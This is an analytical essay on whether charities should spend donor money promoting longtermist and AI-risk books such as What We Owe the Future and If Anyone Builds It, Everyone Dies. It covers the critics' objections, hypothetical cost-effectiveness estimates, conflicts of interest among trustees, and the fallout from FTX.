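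Rejecting neutrality also causes a problem. If you start with 5 billion very happy people, add 5 billion who are slightly less happy, and then share the happiness out so that the average rises, each step looks like an improvement. But after enough repetitions you have a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and you have apparently agreed that this is best. MacAskill is willing to accept this "Repugnant Conclusion", but Alexander said he would rather abandon the axioms.

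Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, was more favourable. He thinks that good future lives have value, and that one can believe this without being a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes only by total welfare. This is a useful correction, since a person could give future lives some weight and still prefer a smaller, happier world. It won't persuade anyone who gives possible people no weight, but they could still accept Ord's simplest argument, that a catastrophe would kill the people who are alive now.

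Regina Rini, who reviewed MacAskill's book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, worried about how much longtermism asks of us and how little we know about the distant effects of what we do. If future people count and vastly outnumber us, our obligations to them might have no clear limit. MacAskill answers this objection by making the theory more modest. He claims only that future people matter significantly, and compares this to the way caring about your own children doesn't mean ignoring strangers.

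Rini's worry about ignorance is harder to answer. MacAskill's best historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks depended on a fairly small number of campaigners. Alexander agreed that they ended slavery sooner, but wasn't sure slavery would have survived to the present without them. Extinction is an easier case, because we can be certain its effects would last. So Rini's objection becomes stronger as MacAskill moves from preventing extinction towards improving the values of distant societies.

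### Pandemics and crops

Joshua Stein of Georgetown University, who has postgraduate training in public health, checked what the book says about pandemics. MacAskill presents Open Philanthropy as one of the few funders of pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, with a first grant in 2015 and more than $100 million since. Stein replies in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that specialists had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s and that President Bush had announced a $7 billion plan in 2005. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations started in 2017 with $460 million. Stein also asked experts about the passages on climate and nuclear weapons, and they found similar faults.

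Stein overstates his case in places. He compares Open Philanthropy's $100 million with the World Health Organization's entire budget, most of which has nothing to do with pandemic preparedness, and he puts the longtermists three decades behind the specialists, though by his own dates the gap is two. Thorstad, who has little reason to flatter effective altruists, told Pierson and Gibert that they were among the few groups warning about pandemics before COVID-19. Even so, MacAskill's account would give a general reader a badly distorted idea of who had been doing the work, in a passage meant to show how far-sighted longtermists are.

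Climate change prompted a similar argument. In the *Bulletin*, Torres accused longtermists of playing down the crisis. A commenter showed that this was unfair, because the sources Torres cited predict mass poverty, hunger and death, and deny only that warming will cause extinction. The commenter also criticized MacAskill, who had guessed that farming would still be possible after 15 degrees of warming because the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. The commenter said MacAskill had missed his source's main point, which was that crops die at about 45°C but lose nearly all their yield if it is much above 30°C when they flower.

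This looks like a mistake, because maize that survives but produces no grain feeds nobody. It matters less for the warming that scientists expect this century, which is far below 15 degrees, and farmers could move some crops towards the poles. But it matters a good deal for MacAskill's argument that we could probably still grow food even under extreme warming, which relies on the claim. Nobody has said whether any of the 106 experts read that sentence.

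### What general readers didn't get

Some of the book's gaps were deliberate. In a 2019 forum post, MacAskill discussed whether "longtermism" should mean a particular concern for how the long run goes or the stronger view that the long run should concern us most. According to Torres, MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right. He recommended the weaker definition anyway, because policymakers and the public would find it attractive and because "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if they accepted it.

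Reich and Manuali, in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, call the mildness of MacAskill's book public relations. In an early draft of an academic paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote that we can often ignore the effects of our actions over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. That would change almost everything about charity. The book's version is so mild that Reich and Manuali doubt it needs a new theory to support it. They think MacAskill either hid a radical position or wrote a long defence of common sense.

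Their dilemma is too simple, because authors often defend the weaker of two claims when it is easier to prove, and anyone who accepts the strong view must accept the weak one too. MacAskill also explains the difference in an appendix on definitions. But a reader deciding whether to join a movement would want to know that its best-known author leaned towards the stronger view, and an appendix is a poor place to find out. Alexander, a much friendlier reviewer, made the related complaint that he finished the book without learning which practical questions longtermism answers differently from ordinary concern for people alive today.

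Digital minds are almost absent as well. Greaves and MacAskill have estimated that the Milky Way could hold 10^45 people living in computer simulations, but *What We Owe the Future* mentions digital minds only as a source of extra researchers. When a Reddit user asked whether the book covered their potential numbers and well-being, MacAskill said he had really wanted to discuss the subject but didn't have space. Torres suspects he feared it would sound too strange. Both explanations could be true, since authors tend to cut what they think readers will dislike. The book spends several pages on identical human figures, which suggests that space wasn't the only reason. Leaving out digital minds doesn't weaken the book's argument, which already involves plenty of future people, but it does hide how odd a future some longtermists hope for.

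MacAskill had a better reason for another omission, and he told readers he was making it. He played down biological weapons because al-Qaeda had apparently begun a programme to develop them after reading alarming articles about them in the Western press.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the movement. One effective altruist complained on its forum that MacAskill's book was confused about the risk from AI and misled outsiders by presenting a way of thinking that hardly any longtermists used. MacAskill treats AI mainly as something that could lock in bad values for a very long time, and he doesn't count an AI takeover as extinction, because the AI would survive. Many people who work on AI safety fear instead that it will kill everyone within their lifetimes. The complaint is one person's opinion, and MacAskill was entitled to his own view. But donors who wanted the book to explain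 the movement's thinking on AI got an account that some of its members didn't recognise.

### The 2025 book

Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible*. She found that Yudkowsky and Soares, too, had left out the part of the argument that specialists most dispute, although they did not soften their conclusion. Collier herself takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously.

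Collier's main objection concerns "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will jump abruptly from below human ability to far above it. The authors say humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. She thinks this makes sense if AI changes so quickly that earlier systems can teach us nothing. But if progress is continuous, researchers can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. The book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it.

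Collier also noticed that the authors' conclusions had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. They now argue that AI will have alien values because companies grow it from data instead of designing it by hand. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand. She advised newcomers to skip the book and read his old blog posts, which at least contain the full argument.

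In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that his case doesn't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, but Yudkowsky has a point. Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time that an AI is strong enough to defeat us if it tries, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail then. Gradual progress would undermine his certainty, though, because it gives people time to notice warnings and prepare. Readers would have needed the case for fast takeoff to judge the book's title. Yudkowsky had been making that case online since the 2000s, but he and Soares left most of it out of the book.

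## Is a book campaign a good and legitimate use of charitable money?

A flawed book can still be worth promoting, and publishers have little reason to promote it as much as might be good for society. A publisher earns the same from a reader who forgets the book within a week as from one who leaves a job to work on pandemic prevention. It stops advertising when another pound spent on publicity no longer brings in a pound of profit. Donors who care about what readers do next can reasonably keep paying for publicity beyond that point, even for years after the publisher has moved on to newer books.

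Books also suit this subject because the case for spending more on existential risk combines disputed probabilities with disputed ethics. A book has room for both, as well as for objections and for notes that let critics check the sources, while an author on a talk show gets ten minutes. Even so, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares all left out things that specialists wanted to see.

Supporters can argue that even if most readers do nothing, the campaign could be worth many times its cost if a few spend decades on useful work or one persuades a government to fund it. This argument is reasonable, but without numbers it would justify almost any budget.

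### What might a changed career cost?

Nobody has counted the careers that changed because of *What We Owe the Future*, so this example is hypothetical. If Forethought's £1.66 million of marketing produced 50,000 sales that the publisher would not otherwise have made, each extra sale cost about £33. If half the buyers read the book, each reader cost about £66. If one reader in 1,000 then changed career, the campaign produced 25 career changes at about £66,000 each.

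That is roughly a year's salary for a skilled professional. It would be cheap if the person went on to do twenty years of valuable work, although somebody would still have to pay for the work itself. But the answer depends heavily on each assumption.

| Hypothetical assumptions | Cost per career change |
|---|---|
| 50,000 extra sales, half read, 1 reader in 1,000 changes career | £66,000 |
| Only 10,000 extra sales | £332,000 |
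| Only one buyer in five reads the book | £166,000 |
| Half of those who changed career would have done so anyway | £133,000 |
| 1 reader in 10,000 changes career | £664,000 |
| 1 reader in 100 changes career | £6,600 |
| 10,000 extra sales, one in five read, 1 reader in 10,000 changes career | £8.3 million |
| 100,000 extra sales, half read, 1 reader in 100 changes career | £3,300 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 2,500. Under the assumptions behind the £8.3 million figure, the campaign would most likely change nobody's career.

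The figure of 50,000 extra sales looks too high, since it exceeds the rough estimate of the book's total sales based on its royalties. The example also leaves out Forethought's salaries and all its spending after June 2022. But it also leaves out any effect on people who heard MacAskill on a podcast and never bought the book.

### Giving the book away

Peter Singer's charity, The Life You Can Save, bought the rights to his 2009 book of the same name from its publishers in 2018. The book argues that people in rich countries should give more to those in extreme poverty. In December 2019 the charity released an updated edition as a free ebook and audiobook, with narrators including Stephen Fry and Paul Simon. The Life You Can Save's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) puts the extra spending on the launch at about $367,000 and reports that the charity distributed more than 25,000 copies in the first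 month. A staff member later said that the rights had cost only $30,000, though the negotiations took years.

For the following year, The Life You Can Save's *Annual Report 2020* (2023) counts about 40,000 copies, well below what the charity had hoped for. Even that total includes abridged versions, among them a 15-minute summary that nearly 10,000 people read or listened to in December. Dividing the launch costs by all the copies and summaries gives less than $6 each, compared with about $44 for each extra sale in the hypothetical example. But many free copies probably go unread, and reading or hearing a 15-minute summary isn't equivalent to reading the book.

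The results for donations are more encouraging. The head of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, credited the new edition with inspiring more than 200 pledges. If none of those people would have pledged otherwise, the launch cost about $1,800 per pledge. The Life You Can Save reports that its supporters gave $14.2 million to its recommended charities in 2020, a correction of the higher figure it first announced. Most of that can't be due to the free edition, because supporters had given more than $13 million in 2019, when that edition was available for only the last month. Excluding gifts of $1 million or more, donations rose by 82 percent. The book may explain some of the rise, but the pandemic probably made people more generous too.

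Singer had an advantage that Ord and MacAskill lack, because his readers can donate right away and the charity can count the money. People who finish *The Precipice* have no equally obvious next step. Buying back the rights to Ord's book might still be a good use of money, since a publisher will probably accept less for an older title than for a new one. The new owner could give away translations and update the risk estimates.

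### Videos and research

Online video may be cheaper still. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Chen and Abramovitch estimated how much attention a dollar buys. They multiplied each video's views by its length and the share watched, and adjusted the result for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how far they themselves agreed with it. Good channels produced 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar.

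Since the adjustments are matters of opinion, unadjusted minutes make a fairer comparison with books. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, had spent about $1 million to get 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or 32 minutes per dollar. The hypothetical book campaign costs about $88 per reader. If the book takes ten hours to read, that is about seven minutes of reading per dollar.

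The video estimates are rough, and they come from Manifund, which also funds such videos. One creator replied that Chen and Abramovitch had understated his viewing time tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that his score should have been 389 instead of 18. Minutes of viewing are also a poor guide to what viewers do. The same creator said that a small channel's video with at most 80,000 views prompted more than 2,000 emails to politicians, while one with 1.4 million views apparently prompted far fewer. Even so, a donor who mainly wants to reach a lot of people should probably try video first. A book makes more sense for reaching the smaller number of people who want the whole argument.

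Some critics want scholarship to come before promotion. In the forum post *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer complained that people in the field had adopted some ideas wholesale with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. One was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Advertising makes this problem worse if it spreads an idea before specialists have tested it. In the year to June 2022, Forethought gave out £851,806 in grants, some of it to researchers, and spent about twice as much on marketing.

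The usual reply is that hardly anyone reads academic papers. Publication can take years, and by one estimate the top philosophy journals accept only 3 to 5 percent of submissions. Peer review also may not produce the debate that critics want. In a forum comment, Thorstad wrote that the most common reason leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism is that the editors or referees consider its ideas too weak to be worth criticising.

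Open-access academic books are a reasonable compromise, since scholars edit them and anyone can download them. *An Anthology of Global Risk* includes *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), which criticises assumptions that Ord and MacAskill largely share. Such a volume won't get its editors television interviews, but donors can fund both academic books and popular campaigns. Forethought could have moved about £166,000, a tenth of its marketing budget, into research on the book's weakest arguments without losing many readers.

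### Should donors have this much influence?

A campaign could be cheap and effective and still be an objectionable way for rich people to use their money. Rob Reich's *Just Giving* describes large-scale philanthropy as a way of turning private wealth into public influence, with tax advantages and very little accountability. Emma Saunders-Hastings's *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) argues that we should judge philanthropy by its political consequences as well as its benefits, because it can give the wealthy too much say in public life and be paternalistic towards the people it is supposed to help.

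In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary makes a similar case against this movement in particular. She argues that tax exemptions take money out of public budgets, and that longtermist organisations then use their wealth to promote priorities voters never chose. She also thinks rich donors like longtermism because it poses no challenge to the economic system that made them rich. MacAskill says in his book that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective nonprofits.

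Crary offers little direct evidence of the donors' motives, but her argument doesn't really depend on it. If billionaires favour one view of the future, for whatever reason, it will get more advertising than rivals such as Crary's, which had no £1.66 million campaign to promote it.

A book, though, is more open than most ways of buying influence, such as private lobbying. Anyone can read *What We Owe the Future*, quote it and attack it, as Setiya, Rini and Crary did in well-known publications. The worry about paternalism is also weak, because readers can stop reading. Donors routinely pay for advocacy on climate change, animal welfare and poverty. A rule against promoting contested ideas with charitable money would also have stopped Singer's free edition.

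Reich himself defends foundations that pursue "discovery", by which he means innovations with a long time horizon. Research on existential risk fits this description well, but advertising a finished book fits it less well because the author has already reached their conclusions.

The campaign was probably within the legal purposes of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), which include education about the ethics of career choices and any other charitable purpose the trustees choose. That does little to show whether the spending was fair to the public. Readers can take an advertising campaign into account only if they know about it, so Forethought's failure to publish a budget is a bigger problem than having one.

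### Are critics free to object?

The openness of books is a good defence only if critics feel able to speak. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the study of existential risk needed more diverse researchers and more democratic policy recommendations. Cremer said that senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and that some tried to stop the paper's publication. She and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

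The funders' public response was friendly. MacAskill apologised for what the paper's writers had gone through and offered to help fund critical work. Several grantmakers welcomed the paper, and one wrote that whoever had predicted an angry reaction "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Another commenter thought the paper had met hostility because it made too many claims and didn't argue for enough of them.

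The funders may well have been sincere, but researchers can still keep quiet if they think they will lose their jobs if they guess wrong. This is a particular problem for trade books because many of the specialists best able to check a book about existential risk depend on the same donors who pay to promote it. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's later publication in an academic volume shows that determined critics can get published, but not how many others gave up.

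### Who sat on the board?

The accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) for the year to June 2022 list MacAskill, Ord and Claire Zabel among its trustees. MacAskill therefore helped govern a charity that was spending heavily on his book. Open Philanthropy names Zabel as the investigator for its two 2020 grants to promote *The Precipice*, which went to the same charity under its earlier name.

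Ord resigned on 29 July 2022. The accounts give starting dates for trustees who joined on or after 1 July 2021, but none for MacAskill, Ord or Zabel, so all three had presumably joined before then. The accounts don't show whether Ord or Zabel was already on the board in January 2020. If Zabel joined later, there was no overlap when Open Philanthropy recommended the grants.

As company directors, the trustees had a legal duty to declare any interest in the charity's dealings. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also advises trustees with a conflict of interest to stay out of the decision. The accounts show that the charity received the royalties from both men's books, including £22,865 from *The Precipice* that year. This removes much of the financial conflict, though an author's reputation still benefits when a charity advertises his book. Zabel's work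 for Open Philanthropy isn't in the note on related parties, but this need not be an omission, because the accounting rules mainly cover people who control or help to run the other organisation.

None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. In a small movement the same few people often sit on several boards, and a grantmaker may want a trustee who understands the charity. But the accounts and the grant page don't show who took part in which decision, so an outsider has to trust that people with a conflict of interest stood aside.

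### The collapse of FTX

The campaign's dependence on one author became a liability when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student and MacAskill advised him to earn a lot of money and give it away. MacAskill later advised the FTX Future Fund, which, according to Crary, committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) received £1,478,708 from FTX Foundation in the year to June 2022, while one of Effective Ventures' trustees was also FTX Foundation's chief executive.

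After the bankruptcy, the charity warned that it might have to return money from FTX. The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry in December, which is not in itself a finding of wrongdoing. There is no public evidence that FTX paid for the book campaign, but the association was damaging. Forethought had spent months making MacAskill the public face of longtermism, and he had appeared on *The Daily Show* about six weeks before the bankruptcy. Many people who had just heard of longtermism knew of one author and one donor, then learned that the donor's company had collapsed amid allegations of fraud.

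*The Precipice* seems to have suffered less. The public linked Ord less closely to Bankman-Fried, and Open Philanthropy kept funding the Eon contest. Donors can limit this kind of damage by supporting several authors, preferably ones who disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy partly did this when it paid to publicise Christian's and Fisher's books, but those sums were tiny compared with the spending on MacAskill's campaign.

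### What could a funder require?

Some safeguards would cost almost nothing. A funder could require the campaign to publish its total budget and main donors within a year of launch. Authors who sit on a charity's board could leave decisions about their own books to the other trustees, and the minutes could record this. If a grantmaker's employee sits on the board, a colleague could investigate grants to that charity instead.

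Cremer wanted to go much further by breaking up the big funders, protecting whistle-blowers, opening funding decisions to scrutiny and paying for critical work. Breaking up Open Philanthropy would be an extreme response to a book campaign, but paying critics is easy and directly addresses their fear that criticism will cost them money.

The most useful requirement would be independent, paid reviews. A funder could choose five specialists who don't depend on its grants, including some known sceptics, pay them all the same whatever they concluded, and publish their reviews before the launch. At a hypothetical £5,000 each, the reviews would have cost £25,000, or 1.5 percent of Forethought's marketing bill.

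Commissioning reviews isn't enough if nobody acts on them. Thorstad recalled that Open Philanthropy used to pay academics to review some of its better-known reports, that not all the reviews were enthusiastic, and that Open Philanthropy didn't always act on them. Reviewers can be wrong, so a funder shouldn't promise to follow their advice, but it could withhold the advertising money until the author had answered their main objections in print.
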